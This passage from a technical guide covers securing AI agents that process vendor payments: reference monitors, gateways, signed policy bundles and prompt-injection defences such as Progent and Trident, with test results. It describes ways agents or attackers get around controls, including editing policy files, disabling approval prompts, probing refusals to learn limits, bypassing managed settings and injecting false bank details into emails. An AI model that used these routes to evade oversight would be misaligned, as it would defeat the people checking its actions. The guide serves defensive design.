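The chance that a flagged request is fraudulent is 9.5 ÷ 109.3, or about 9%. The company investigates about two alarms a week and misses one fraud every two years. That workload is manageable, but an employee who has cleared ten honest vendors in a row may clear the eleventh request without much thought.

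The result depends heavily on the 2%. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that about 80% of the 180 million checks in France's first month produced a match or partial match. LUXHUB's *VOP User Group 7* reports that the rate on a Luxembourg platform has stayed above 90% since December 2025. These rates come from ordinary payments, so they are only a rough guide to changes of vendor details. If a company flagged every request without a positive name check, and 10% to 20% of honest changes failed the check, it would get 500 to 1,000 false alarms a year. A failed name check is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate a request than as a reason to reject it.

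Calling every vendor also takes time. At 15 minutes per call, 20 changes a day would take five hours. Stewart describes these calls as time-consuming and difficult for busy staff, and a company with an AI agent will be tempted to give the agent the whole job.

### Which steps an agent may do

An agent can safely do much of the work if it can stop a change but can't approve one. A forged letter might mislead the agent into flagging an honest vendor, who would then wait a few days. If the agent could also approve changes, a forged letter might mislead it into confirming a thief's account, and the money would be lost.

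| Task | Who should do it |
|---|---|
| Read the request and fill in the pending field | Agent |
| Compare the sender's email domain with the vendor's, and look for other warning signs | Agent, which may add a flag but not remove one |
| Choose the phone number and the name to check | A fixed program that reads the contract file |
| Send the name check and store the result | A fixed program, with the agent able to read the result |
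| Call the vendor | An employee who did not prepare the request |
| Approve the change and copy it into the record | A second employee, using a login the agent doesn't have |
| Send notices to old contacts and apply the cap | A fixed program that the agent can't switch off |

The same agent should not both prepare a change and confirm it. Suppose the forged letter reads "our phones are down, please use this new number". The agent fills in the form, calls that number, and records a successful call-back when the thief says everything is in order. The log shows two completed steps, but the thief supplied the evidence for both, so the record stays untrusted under the minimum rule.

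A second agent could perhaps make the calls, if it never saw the letter and the program gave it only the vendor's name and the phone number from the contract. The program could then compare the account number the vendor read out with the pending one. The two agents would no longer rely on the same source, though they could still make the same mistakes. An employee should make the final decision until the company has tested this arrangement with forged requests.

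The company's uncertain legal position is another reason to limit what the agent decides. RUSI points out that permission to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details is narrower than permission to choose who gets paid, and that UK rules don't settle which permission a customer grants when setting up an agent. The UK's reimbursement scheme covers consumers, charities and very small businesses that a fraudster has deceived, but it is unclear whether the scheme applies when the fraudster deceived only their software.

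## Keeping rules and records out of the agent's reach

Requiring an employee to approve a bank change achieves nothing if the agent can edit the approved record or the rules that protect it. An agent that can edit the monitor's settings file could raise the $50,000 limit without approval. The agent never has a good reason to change the rules that govern it, so a company can make them read-only. Vendor records need different protection because updating them may well be part of the agent's job.

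### Six ways to protect the rules

| Design | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to edit the rules | Edits by an agent that follows the instruction | Prompt injection, or an agent that edits the file to finish its task |
| File permissions, with the agent running as the file's owner | Accidental edits | The agent can give itself permission again |
| Settings that only an administrator can write | Edits by programs with ordinary rights | Anyone with administrator rights, and programs that ignore the settings |
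| A monitor in a separate process | Changes to the monitor's memory from inside the agent's program | Calls that go around the monitor |
| A gateway with its own identity and credentials | Calls that go around the monitor | Harmful calls that the rules allow, and the people who run the gateway |
| A policy store in a separate account with separate administrators | Rule changes by whoever runs the agent or the gateway | Mistakes, dishonesty or stolen logins among the store's administrators |

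#### An instruction, or a read-only file

An operator can write "do not edit limits.json" in the agent's instructions. This is easy to do and prevents some accidents, but the computer doesn't enforce it.

Marking the file read-only may not stop the agent from changing it. Operating systems mostly grant permissions to user accounts, and an agent normally runs under the account of the person who started it. If that account owns the file, the agent can remove the read-only mark with one command. On Linux and macOS, it may also be able to delete the file and create another with the same name, because deletion depends on the folder's permissions.

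A link in a protected folder can cause the same weakness. The setup guide *Claude Code* installs a copy of the policy file, owned by the system administrator, rather than a link to a file in the user's own folder, because any program running as that user, including the agent the policy is meant to restrict, could rewrite the linked file.

#### Settings that only an administrator can write

Several companies offer settings for their agents that ordinary users can't override. Anthropic's *Managed settings* describes a policy file for its coding agent, Claude Code. An administrator places the file in a system folder, and its settings override the user's and the project's, with a few exceptions, most of which let a stricter value apply. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes similar "requirements" for Codex. They can, for example, rule out the mode in which the agent never asks for approval.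 If a user's setting conflicts with a requirement, Codex switches to a permitted value and notifies the user. Snowflake's *Managed settings (organization policy)* covers CoCo, whose policy file is also stored where only an administrator can change it.

OpenAI (2026) applies these controls to its own staff and requires Codex to work inside a sandbox. OpenAI also manages a list that allows expected sites and blocks unwanted ones, and Codex needs approval to reach unfamiliar ones.

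Such settings would stop an agent from switching off its own approval prompts, as Copilot once could. They still have gaps that an administrator should know about:

- A developer with administrator rights can edit the policy file, and so can an agent that is able to use those rights. Device-management software can put the original back on a schedule, which limits how long an edit lasts.
- By default, developers can add entries to Claude Code's lists of permitted actions. The administrator has to set a separate lock to make the company's list the only one.
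- The settings bind one product. A developer who reaches the same model through another program is outside them. Even within a product, coverage can vary: CoCo's desktop version reads the account restrictions in its policy file but doesn't enforce them.
- Protecting the file too tightly can disable it. Claude Code refuses to start if the file contains garbled text, but if the operating system won't let it read the file and no other administrator's policy is present, it starts without the policy.

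Companies can also send the settings from the supplier's servers. Anthropic's *Server-managed settings* calls this "a client-side control, not a security boundary", because users can bypass it without administrator rights on devices the company doesn't manage. For instance, Claude Code skips the download if a user sets an environment variable that selects another model provider. A new installation may also run briefly before the settings first arrive.

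According to OpenAI, Codex continues without its cloud requirements if it can't download them and has no valid saved copy. Suppliers change this kind of behaviour between releases, so an administrator should disconnect a test machine from the network and see what the installed version does.

#### A monitor in a separate process

Chinaei's monitor, ARM (Agentic Reference Monitor), runs as a separate process between the agent and its tools. It puts each tool call through four layers of checks and forwards the call only if it passes all four. The layers cover fixed limits (such as forbidden folders), the origin of the data in the call, constraints derived from the tool's schema, and the operator's rules.

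The operator's rules are in a token that doesn't change during the session. But as with Agenra, hostile code inside the same Python program could bypass this protection, so the separate process matters more than the token. No language model takes part in the decision, so the monitor isn't vulnerable to prompt injection. The enforcement code is about 910 lines, which makes Anderson's requirement of complete analysis much more realistic than it was for GCOS III.

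Running the monitor in a separate process from the agent protects the monitor's memory, but not necessarily its files. If both run under the same user account, an agent that can run commands might stop the monitor or edit the rules the monitor loads at its next start. A builder should give the monitor its own account, and preferably its own machine.

Chinaei tested ARM and a simpler monitor on three attacks. ARM blocked all three, and the simpler monitor missed them all. Each decision took less than a millisecond. The attacks tested how well ARM tracks the origin of data and the effects of refusals. None involved an attempt to alter ARM's rules, so the experiment is stronger evidence for ARM's checks than for the separation of its rules from the agent. ARM also works only if every call goes through it, because an agent that can reach a tool's server by another route can avoid the checks.

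Even if an agent cannot change the rules, it can infer them from the monitor's refusals, and Chinaei warns that a series of probes could map a system's access controls. In the payment example, a thief could learn the $50,000 limit this way and keep each payment just below it, leaving only the daily total to cap the loss. ARM treats the first call after a refusal as suspect and blocks it, but this may stop harmless calls and miss an attacker who waits.

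#### A gateway with its own identity and credentials

A gateway that holds the credentials the tools require can stop the agent from bypassing the monitor. In the payment example, the bank would accept instructions only through the gateway's login, which the agent never sees, so the bank would refuse any instructions the agent sent directly.

The company's other logins need the same care. In Oracle's prototype, the storage service still applies the user's ordinary permissions to a request that passes the checks, so the agent can do less than the user but never more. The user in Oracle's example is allowed to delete the sales report, so an agent that got hold of that user's login could delete the report without going through the prototype.

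A gateway can also misuse its authority on someone else's behalf. Engineers call this a confused deputy, and Jin and colleagues list it among the threats to agent systems. For example, if the rules allow a payment to the account on file and a thief has changed it, the gateway pays the thief with valid credentials.

#### A policy store with separate administrators

The team that builds an agent often administers the cloud account where it runs. Someone who stole a developer's login could then change both the agent and its rules. To prevent this, a company can keep the rules in a second cloud account that developers can't change, and have finance and security staff approve each new version. The gateway needs only read access to the rules.

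It is easy to give a monitor's login more access than it needs. Open Policy Agent's guide to storing rules on Amazon's cloud includes a sample permission that allows both uploads and downloads. The guide warns that the engine needs only downloads in production. An engineer who copies the sample unchanged lets the monitor's login overwrite the monitor's own rules.

The gateway's configuration also contains the address of the store it reads. Anyone who can edit that address can point the gateway at their own store, so the address needs the same protection as the rules. Claude Code guards against a similar attack. It saves a copy of the company's settings but ignores any network proxy or server address in that copy until the server confirms the settings, so a tampered copy can't redirect the next download.

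Someone usually controls both cloud accounts, such as the administrator who created them. That person also belongs on the list of those who can change the reference data, and in a small company may be the only administrator. Separating the accounts protects the rules from the agent but not from that person.

### Signed rule files

A digital signature lets a monitor detect changes to a rule file on its way from the store. The signer uses a private key, and the monitor checks the result with a matching public key. In Open Policy Agent's version, the signer lists every file in the bundle with its hash and signs the list. The engine then checks three things:

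1. The signature on the list matches a public key that the operator supplied separately.
2. The list names exactly the files in the bundle.
3. The hash of each file matches the one on the list.

Passing all three checks confirms that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but the rules in them could still be unsound or out of date.

The operator has to turn on signature checking, or the engine will accept unsigned bundles. Open Policy Agent also offers "delta" bundles, which carry small changes to data and arrive faster than full bundles, but they can't be signed. A company might be tempted to use them for vendor accounts, which change often, but it would then lose signatures on the data a thief most wants to alter.

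#### Why old rules need version numbers and expiry dates

Suppose version 11 of the company's rules set the payment limit at $100,000 and version 12 lowered it to $50,000. The signature on version 11 is still valid, so someone who controls the bundle server could send that version again, and the monitor would approve an $80,000 payment without referring it to a person.

The three checks do not prevent this. A bundle may include a revision label and a signing time, but Open Policy Agent does not use the signing time for verification, and none of the listed steps compares revisions.

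The Update Framework, a specification for distributing software updates, deals with the same problem. It grew out of work by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. The Update Framework's *Security* page describes several attacks that apply equally well to rule files:

| Attack | In the payment example | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Rollback | The server sends version 11 after version 12 | Reject any version lower than the highest accepted so far |
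| Freeze | The server keeps sending version 12 after the company has issued version 13 | Put an expiry date in the signed file |
| Mix-and-match | The server combines new rules with an old file of limits | Sign one list of the versions that belong together |
| Fast-forward | An attacker raises the version number to 999,999, so that version 13 looks old | Let the holders of the most closely guarded keys reset the number |

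For a single rule file, the monitor's test becomes:

accept the file if the signature is valid, version ≥ highest version accepted, and current time < expiry date

The monitor needs to check both a file's version number and its expiry date. If it only rejects older versions, an attacker can freeze it on version 12 by supplying that file again after a newer one is released. If it only checks expiry dates, an attacker can return it to version 11 until that file expires. The monitor must also protect its stored version number and its clock, since changing either would defeat the test.

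Rollback checks are easy to get wrong. Cybersecurity Help reports that a Go implementation of The Update Framework checked for rollback incorrectly, which could let an attacker install older software. A builder should test that the monitor rejects an old file with a valid signature.

#### Why the signing key becomes the new target

Even if a monitor requires signatures, an attacker who steals the private key can write any rule and have the monitor accept it. The attacker may not need to steal the key, because many companies would keep it on a server that signs new bundles automatically. Anyone who can add a file to that server's queue can get it signed.

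The Update Framework limits the damage by giving different keys different jobs:

| Key | What it signs | Where the company keeps it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys trusted for the other jobs | Offline |
| Targets | The list of approved files and their hashes | Offline, for files that matter |
| Snapshot | The list of current versions | Depends on how often the files change |
| Timestamp | A regular statement of which snapshot is the latest | Online, so that a program can sign automatically |

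A thief who stole only the timestamp key could hide new rules for a while but could not write any. The company can also give targets keys to the finance director, the head of security and an outside auditor, and require any two of them to sign, so that stealing one key is not enough to change the rules. This helps only if each signer reads the rules first. If both sign whatever the build server sends them, anyone who controls that server can change the rules.

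The signing key must also be kept off the machine that the signature is meant to protect against. *Cache cloud requirements* (gt-oai, 2026) made Codex save a copy of its cloud requirements and sign it with a key built into the program. The copy expires after one hour. The signature is meant to prevent only unsophisticated tampering, because a determined user could extract the key or rebuild Codex without the check. A capable coding agent might be able to do the same.

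### Vendor records can't simply be read-only

Finance agents put the separation of rules and records under strain. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) warns that an agent able to create vendors, approve invoices and release payments combines powers that companies have long kept apart. But a company may have bought the agent precisely so that it would keep the vendor master file up to date. There are three ways to handle this:

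| Answer | What the agent can do with vendor records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remove its write permission | Read them | Employees must make every change |
| Let it propose changes | Fill in a pending field for somebody else to approve | Other people and programs can still change the live record |
| Give the monitor its own verified copy | Edit the vendor master file as its job requires | New accounts wait for checking, and the copy can fall behind |

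Removing write permission suits an agent that only pays invoices, and it is simple and easy to test. But the agent is only one of several parties that can change the record, and suppliers could still do so through the portal.

Letting the agent propose changes, as in the previous section, keeps most of the labour savings, but it too leaves open the nightly import and any other route that skips the pending field.

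With a verified copy, the monitor relies on its own list of vendors and accounts instead of the vendor master file. A new account enters the list only after the call-back, the name check and the second approval. The program that writes to the list uses a login that neither the agent nor the accounts-payable staff have. This protects payments from changes made through any route into the master file, including routes nobody has traced.

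The intake procedure then matters most. Chinaei calls the step that raises a value's trust "declassification" and treats it as an open problem, because the checker must be hard to manipulate and outside the language model's control.

If the company first fills the new list by copying its whole vendor master file, it also copies any thief's account already in the file. A record of past payments wouldn't reveal such an account, since Kendra Walker's false accounts received payments for a year without complaint from the vendors. The company should confirm each account before first paying it from the new list, starting with the vendors it pays most.

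### The copy at work on the $48,200 payment

Let R(vendor) be the account in the vendor master file, as before, and C(vendor) the account in the monitor's copy. The payment test becomes:

allow the payment if account = C(vendor) and amount ≤ L

Suppose the vendor's confirmed account ends in 4417. A thief has an account ending in 9082, and the vendor may later move to one ending in 6630.

| What has happened | R(vendor) | C(vendor) | Account in the call | Verdict |
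|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | 4417 | 4417 | 4417 | Allow |
| A thief has changed the vendor master file | 9082 | 4417 | 9082 | Hold and check |
| The vendor has moved, but nobody has confirmed it | 6630 | 4417 | 6630 | Hold and check |
| The vendor has moved, but the agent uses an old invoice | 6630 | 4417 | 4417 | Allow |

The monitor can't distinguish the thief's account change from the vendor's, so it holds both payments and sends both new accounts for checking. If the check takes two days, it prevents the payment to the thief but delays the honest vendor's $48,200 by two days.

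If its copy is out of date, the monitor will approve a payment on an old invoice to an account the vendor no longer uses. Often this does little harm, because the vendor still owns the account or the bank returns the money. It is serious if the vendor stopped using the account because a criminal had taken control of it. The company therefore needs to be able to block an account faster than it can add one. An employee who confirms by phone that account 4417 is no longer safe should be able to block it at once, even though account 6630 still has to go through every check.

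Delivery also adds delay, and a withdrawal could take seven minutes to reach the monitor if its copy of the list comes through the bundles described earlier. The monitor can avoid this by reading the list directly each time it makes a decision. Alternatively, the gateway can hold each approved payment for ten minutes and check again for withdrawals before sending it.

Confirmations of vendors' accounts also go out of date. The Update Framework recommends that trust "should expire if it is not renewed", but applying this to every vendor would take a lot of staff time. To reconfirm 10,000 vendors every year, a company would have to make 40 calls per working day, which is ten hours of work if each call takes 15 minutes. It could instead reconfirm a vendor only when a large payment is due and the last confirmation is more than a year old.

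### Closing the gap between checking and paying

Even a perfect copy fails if the payment system doesn't use it. Suppose the agent's tool takes an invoice number, and the payment system looks up the vendor's account by itself:

1. On Monday, the monitor finds that the invoice gives account 4417, which matches its copy, and approves the payment.
2. On Tuesday, a thief changes the vendor master file to 9082.
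3. On Thursday, the payment system runs its weekly batch, reads 9082 from the vendor master file and sends $48,200 there.

The payment system used a different value from the one the monitor had checked, which security engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. The gap between check and use can last milliseconds or days. A thief who changed the vendor master file before Monday doesn't need to time the change to fall within that gap.

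To prevent this, the gateway should execute exactly the values that the monitor checked. After approving the payment, the monitor writes a complete instruction with the account number, amount, currency and invoice number. The gateway sends that instruction to the bank, and no later program looks up the account again. If the company's payment system has to look up the account itself, the gateway should compare the result with the approved instruction and stop the payment if they differ.

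ARM closes part of this gap because it forwards the call it has just checked. It also pins each tool's input schema at first use and refuses later calls if the schema has changed. But Chinaei's design can't control what the tool does next. If the call contains only an invoice number, the tool may still fetch the wrong account.

Fixed values can become out of date while they wait, so each instruction should expire after a short time, such as ten minutes. If the bank hasn't received it by then, the monitor should check again. The gateway should also use each instruction only once, or a repeated message could pay the same invoice twice.

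Running totals have a similar gap. Suppose the company has paid $150,000 of its $200,000 daily allowance when two payments of $48,200 arrive together. Each check reads $150,000, calculates $198,200 and approves. The day's total is then $246,400. To prevent this, the monitor must check the total and add the new payment to it in one step that no other payment can interrupt. It must also subtract the amount if the payment fails.

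For a coding agent, the data that needs protecting may be a whole file. A monitor might read a script and approve it as harmless, and the agent could then edit the script before it runs. To prevent this, the monitor should copy the script to a folder that the agent can't write to, then check and run that copy.

### Delays, outages and emergencies

Each of these protections can stop legitimate work. The hardest choice is what to do when the source of the rules is unreachable. By default, Claude Code continues with the last settings it saved. Administrators can instead require it to fetch fresh settings before it starts, but Anthropic warns that developers then can't start it while the server is unreachable. A company may reasonably let a coding assistant run on saved rules, but an agent that handles payments should stop once its saved rules expire.

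The expiry period sets the balance. If the company signs a fresh file every r hours and each file lasts E hours, then:

- an attacker who blocks new files can keep an old one in force for up to E hours
- the monitor can survive a signing or network outage of at least E − r hours

If the reference data is signed every hour and expires after 24 hours, the monitor can keep working through a 23-hour outage, but an attacker can keep a lower payment limit from reaching it for a day. Shortening the expiry time to two hours limits that delay to two hours, but an outage of just over an hour could then stop payments.

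Approval procedures designed for working hours make emergency changes difficult. If a vendor reports on a Saturday that a criminal controls its account, the company can't wait until Monday for two people to sign new rules. The safest shortcut permits only changes that make the monitor stricter. One employee on call could block a vendor or lower a limit, but allowing a new account or raising a limit would still require two people. OpenAI's Codex restricts changes in this way. Administrators can add command rules to its requirements, but those rules can only use "prompt" or "forbidden", not "allow", and if rules conflict, the strictest one applies.

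Sometimes an urgent payment is over the limit. Raising the limit for an hour would also raise it for every other payment the agent proposes in that hour. It is safer to leave the agent's rules as they are and have two employees make the payment themselves through the bank's website, using the account number from the verified copy.

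## Adapting permissions to a task without letting the agent write them

Even if an agent can't change its own rules, someone still has to decide what they should allow. A rule such as "Pay only the account on the vendor record, up to $50,000" suits an agent that only pays invoices. But many companies want an agent that can handle whatever an email asks for, such as a payment, a meeting or a copy of a file. Each task needs different permissions, and often nobody knows which ones until the agent has read the email.

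Suppose an employee forwards a vendor's email and asks the agent to take care of it. A rule written beforehand can't name the payee. If the rule allows payments to any account, a thief who adds a line to the email may get the money, but if it allows no payments, the agent can't do the job.

In *Contextual Agent Security*, Tsai and Bagdasarian (2025) measured both errors with an agent that handled files and email on a Linux computer. Without any rules, the agent completed 14.0 of 20 tasks on average. A fixed rule that allowed everything except deletion let it complete 12.2 but did not stop inappropriate actions. A fixed rule that blocked every change let it complete none, because every task required the agent to write something.

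A company could instead withdraw the agent's tools as soon as it reads anything untrusted. Dongol (2026) proves in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that an injection then can't leak anything the task wouldn't reveal, provided that each injected instruction causes a single tool call and the agent never gets the tools back. But an agent that has to reply to an untrusted email would lose its reply tool on reading it. A monitor that denies every call also passes Dongol's security test, so somebody has to measure separately whether the agent can still do its work.

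### Letting a language model write the rules

A language model can also write new rules for each task, but how safe this is depends on what that model reads.

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, gives the rule-writing model only the user's request, the tools' documentation and any context that the developer has marked as trusted, such as the company's email addresses. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the model wrote rules that forbade deletion and let the agent send mail only from the user's account, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. A fixed program checked each proposed action against these rules. The agent completed 12.0 of the 20 tasks, almost as many as under the permissive rule. When the researchers planted an email asking the agent to forward messages about security flaws, Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one that told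 the agent to do what urgent emails asked.

Google Cloud now uses the design in its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, UMass Amherst reports in *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*.

Conseca would struggle with the forwarded vendor email because the rule-writing model never sees it and so can't predict which actions the agent will need. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge this limit. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) raises a second problem. The agent still reads untrusted text, so an attacker could use that text to steer it through a series of actions that each pass the check but together cause harm, such as repeated payments just under the limit.

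The developer also needs to choose carefully what to list as trusted context. The prototype's list included file names, so if an agent saves an attachment under the name its sender chose, the sender can add text to the input of the model that writes the rules.

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let the rules change as the agent learns more. A language model writes the first set from the user's request. After each tool call, it decides whether the rules may need an update, without seeing the result of the call. If they do, it reads the result and proposes new rules. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the two sets. Let A(P) be all the tool calls that policy P allows, and let P′ be the proposed replacement:

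apply the update automatically if A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in", so an update that allows nothing new takes effect at once. Any other update needs approval. An injected instruction may cause the model to propose a broader rule, but the rule won't take effect unless the approver accepts it.

The company chooses the approver, which can be a person or a setting that accepts everything. Shi and colleagues used the accept-everything setting in their main tests to represent a careless user. On AgentDojo, a common set of prompt-injection tests, the share of successful attacks still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. Most of the drop came from the first set of rules, which the model wrote before reading anything untrusted. Those rules alone reduced the share to 2.5%. The approval step can't explain the drop, since the approver refused nothing.

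Even an update that only removes permissions can do harm if it relies on a false record. In Progent's example, the agent looks up the user's name on the messaging service Slack, and the rule is automatically updated to allow messages only to that name. If the lookup returned a thief's name, the update would leave the thief as the only permitted recipient.

### Trident keeps the plan, the data and the rules apart

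*Trident* (2026) describes a system for tasks in which an email legitimately determines part of the plan. In its main example, a manager called Jane forwards a caterer's email containing an invoice and some requests about a staff event. The user asks the agent to carry out the requests in the email, pay from the team account and tell Jane when it is done. An attacker has added two lines to the email, one with new bank details for the caterer and one with a request to send the attendee list, including dietary and access needs, to an outside address.

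Trident divides the work among three language models:

| Model | What it reads | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | The user's request, the tool definitions, data from trusted sources, and short answers about the email | Propose tool calls and ask questions about the email |
| Data model | The email's text, the user's request and one set of questions | Fill in a fixed form |
| Policy model | The user's request, the administrator's rules and the tool definitions | Write rules for the task |

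A reference monitor, which is an ordinary program, checks everything these models produce. The design doesn't rely on any of them behaving well. The caterer's invoice goes through these steps:

1. Before any task begins, the administrator writes the root policy, which applies to every task. In the example, it allows email to colleagues and to vendor contacts on file, and payments of up to $5,000 to any of three vendors on file.
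2. The policy model reads the user's request and writes a task ceiling, the most that the agent may do in this task without further permission. This allows one payment, and email to Jane and one vendor contact.
3. The policy model also writes an initial policy, which states what the agent may do at the start. The agent may read Jane's email and reply to her, but it may not pay anyone yet.
4. The policy model selects templates from the administrator's library. A template is a rule with an empty slot. The payment template permits one payment of up to $5,000 to account θ, and θ can come only from a vendor record. The policy model may lower the cap, but it can't write a template or widen one.
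5. The planner fetches the email and receives a handle, which refers to the stored text without revealing it. It sends the data model a form that asks whether the email contains an invoice and which of the three vendors sent it. The planner sees those two answers. The amount and a draft reply stay hidden behind handles of their own.
6. The planner looks up that vendor's record, and the monitor copies the account number from the record into the slot.
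7. The planner proposes the payment. The monitor confirms that the hidden amount is under the cap, makes the payment and marks the template as used.

The attacker's two lines fail. If the planner proposes to pay the account given in the email, the monitor blocks the payment without asking anyone, because the account did not come from a vendor record. The monitor also blocks sending the attendee list, because the address does not belong to a colleague or a vendor contact.

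The email still determines which of the three vendors gets paid and, up to the cap, how much. A forged email could therefore turn a $900 bill into a $4,900 payment, though the money would go to an account on file.

### How the monitor checks the task's rules

The policy model might misread the request or write a rule that is too broad. Before the task starts, the monitor therefore checks that each set of rules fits inside the next:

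A(P0) ⊆ A(Pceil) ⊆ A(Proot)

P0 is the initial policy, Pceil is the task ceiling and Proot is the root policy. The monitor also tries every account that could fill a template's slot and confirms that the resulting rule stays within the ceiling.

The monitor also checks the order and number of calls, because calls that are harmless alone can do damage together. It keeps a separate count for the ceiling, so a template can't authorise a second payment when the ceiling allows only one. Conseca's rules apply to each action separately, so they would miss harmful combinations.

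These checks can't verify that the ceiling matches what the user wanted. A ceiling that mistakenly allowed two payments could still fit inside the root policy.

Some legitimate tasks need a call that the task's rules don't cover. If the root policy permits the call, the monitor normally shows it to the user with every untrusted value labelled. The user's approval covers that call once. The monitor doesn't ask the policy model for a new rule, because the email may have influenced the planner's choice of call. The user can request a new rule, which the policy model drafts and the user confirms. Neither an approval nor a new rule can allow a call that the root policy doesn't permit.

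Trident treats data as untrusted if an earlier agent task wrote it. Suppose one forged email gets the agent to change a vendor's account number on Monday, and a second asks for a payment on Tuesday. The new account number is untrusted, so the monitor won't put it in the payment's account slot.

This closes the path from the agent to the vendor record, but a clerk or a nightly import can still change the record. If a company's agent maintains the vendor master file, every account the agent updates, even the correct ones, also becomes unusable in the payment template. The company would need to fill the slot from the verified copy described earlier, which the agent can't change.

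### Counting how far an email can steer the agent

Each answer the planner sees gives the email's author some influence over the plan. Trident measures this influence in bits. A question with n possible answers uses log₂ n bits, so a yes-or-no question uses 1 bit and a choice among three vendors uses about 1.58. The monitor counts these bits against an influence budget, β.

The planner also learns from whether a call or question succeeds. If hidden data could affect that outcome, the monitor counts 1 bit against a feedback budget, σ. Once a budget is used up, the monitor gives the planner a standard notice instead of an answer.

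A trace is the full sequence of the planner's proposals, the monitor's replies and the calls that run. If the trusted inputs, the user's decisions and the models' random choices stay the same, the number of traces an attacker can choose from is at most:

2^(β+σ)

One question on the caterer's form has two possible answers and the other has three, and the monitor also reports whether the query succeeded. With budgets just large enough for that form, the attacker could choose among at most 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 traces. If both budgets were zero, nothing in the email could change the trace. *Trident* proves this limit for a formal model of the monitor, and the proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

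The limit soon becomes large. A total of 24 bits allows about 16.8 million traces, and in the paper's tests the median run used 19 to 26 bits of influence and 5 to 10 bits of feedback, depending on the model. The limit does not measure how harmful each trace is, and a single bit can trigger a harmful payment if the rules permit it. The limit also excludes hidden values such as the invoice amount. For a payment agent, the cap and the source of the account number therefore matter more than the budgets.

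### What the tests found

Trident introduces ReplanInject, a set of 45 tasks, 43 of which leave part of the plan to untrusted content. Each task was combined with two attacker goals and four styles of injected text, giving 360 attacked runs in each of three repetitions. The runs used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 31B. The newest models resist the attacks in such tests, so using them would have hidden any difference between the defences. The results are therefore useful for comparing designs, but they don't show how often attacks on current models succeed.

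The comparison included Progent and two other systems, CaMeL and FIDES, which the researchers tested with only two of the models. CaMeL writes its whole plan before it reads untrusted data. FIDES hides untrusted values from its planner and, in the version below, asks the user to approve calls that break its rules. The ranges cover the models tested. The ideal reviewer rejects every request that shows the attacker's call.

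| System | Attacked runs that completed the task | Successful attacks, every request approved | Successful attacks, ideal reviewer | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2% to 68.1% | 12.9% to 68.1% | No requests to review | $0.005 to $0.045 |
| CaMeL | 8.8% to 9.8% | 0% | No requests to review | $0.063 to $0.120 |
| Progent | 33.9% to 68.7% | 7.0% to 41.8% | 5.8% to 11.9% | $0.012 to $0.102 |
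| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% to 75.2% | 6.0% to 6.5% | 0% | $0.038 to $0.115 |
| Trident | 54.2% to 74.2% | 3.4% to 4.8% | 0% | $0.10 to $0.24 |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed fewer than one task in ten because it fixed the plan too early. FIDES completed more tasks than Trident with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 75.2% against 64.4%. But in most runs its planner read text derived from untrusted data, and after that only the user's review could stop the attacker from getting the payment. Under Trident, an approved call must still pass the root policy.

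Progent's attack success rates of 7.0% to 41.8% come from approving every update, the setting Shi and colleagues used for their careless user. The results with an ideal reviewer are a fairer test of the design, but 5.8% to 11.9% of attacks still succeeded. One likely reason is that an update can permit a whole tool without naming the account the attacker will use, so the reviewer sees nothing suspicious to reject.

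Dongol uses an agent that sends replies to show why the scope of an approval matters. If the user approves the next use of the "send" tool, an injected instruction can use that approval to send private data before the agent sends the real reply. If the user approves the exact reply, the injected instruction can send only that reply.

Trident's attack success rate of zero also depends on an attentive reviewer. Trident asked for approval about once per attacked run, and only 5.7% to 8.8% of those requests showed the attacker's call. In ordinary work, most emails contain no attack, so that share would be much lower, and a busy employee might start approving requests by habit. By the paper's calculation, a reviewer who wrongly approved one in ten of the attacker's calls would have let at most 0.6% of the attacks succeed.

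The researchers also designed attacks specifically against Trident. The most successful attack presented the attacker's account as a correction to the payment the user had asked for. It succeeded in 10.0% of runs with GPT-4.1 when every request was approved. The reviewer sees a payment they expect and has to notice that the account number is different.

#### Failures and costs

In the 18 tasks where the content determined which actions to take, Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of attacked runs. Across the whole test, tasks failed mainly because of the planner's mistakes, not attacks. In 27 of the 48 failed runs that the researchers read, the planner had chosen the wrong record, value or tool. In a payment task, choosing the wrong vendor record would fill the slot with a trusted account that belonged to somebody else.

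With GPT-4.1, Trident cost 3.8 times as much as Progent. A run took 34 seconds on average with that model and 96 seconds with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The extra cost and delay matter little for a payment of $48,200, but a company that wants an agent to sort thousands of emails a day might object to both.

Somebody also has to write the root policy. To see how much this work contributed, the researchers repeated the test once with GPT-4.1 and generic rules. The generic rules allowed every read, but every write had to be either permitted by the task's own rules or approved.

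| Result with GPT-4.1 | Hand-written root policies | Generic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked runs that completed the task | 54.2% | 52.5% |
| Successful attacks, every request approved | 4.1% | 5.8% |
| Successful attacks, ideal reviewer | 0% | 0% |
| Requests per attacked run | 0.91 | 1.07 |

The hand-written policies made little difference here. They would matter more with a careless reviewer, because the generic rules let a reviewer approve almost anything. But hand-written rules can have gaps. On AgentDojo, one of the 909 attacks against Trident with gpt-oss-120b succeeded because the root policy let any task open any web page.

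### Agenra's designated lookups and use limits

Agenra also allows rules with values that are filled in later, but the company's application supplies the rules before the agent starts, and no language model writes them. In the main example from Shivakumar and colleagues, the agent must send Alice the public part of a private report once, without knowing her address in advance.

The rule for sending contains a slot for the address, and only a designated lookup can fill it. The application specifies the lookup's tool, its exact arguments and the result field that holds the address. An address from an email can't fill the slot, even if the email looks like a directory entry. Repeating the lookup changes nothing unless it returns a different address, in which case the monitor closes the slot for the rest of the task. This catches a directory entry that changes between two lookups, but not one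 that was already wrong at the first lookup.

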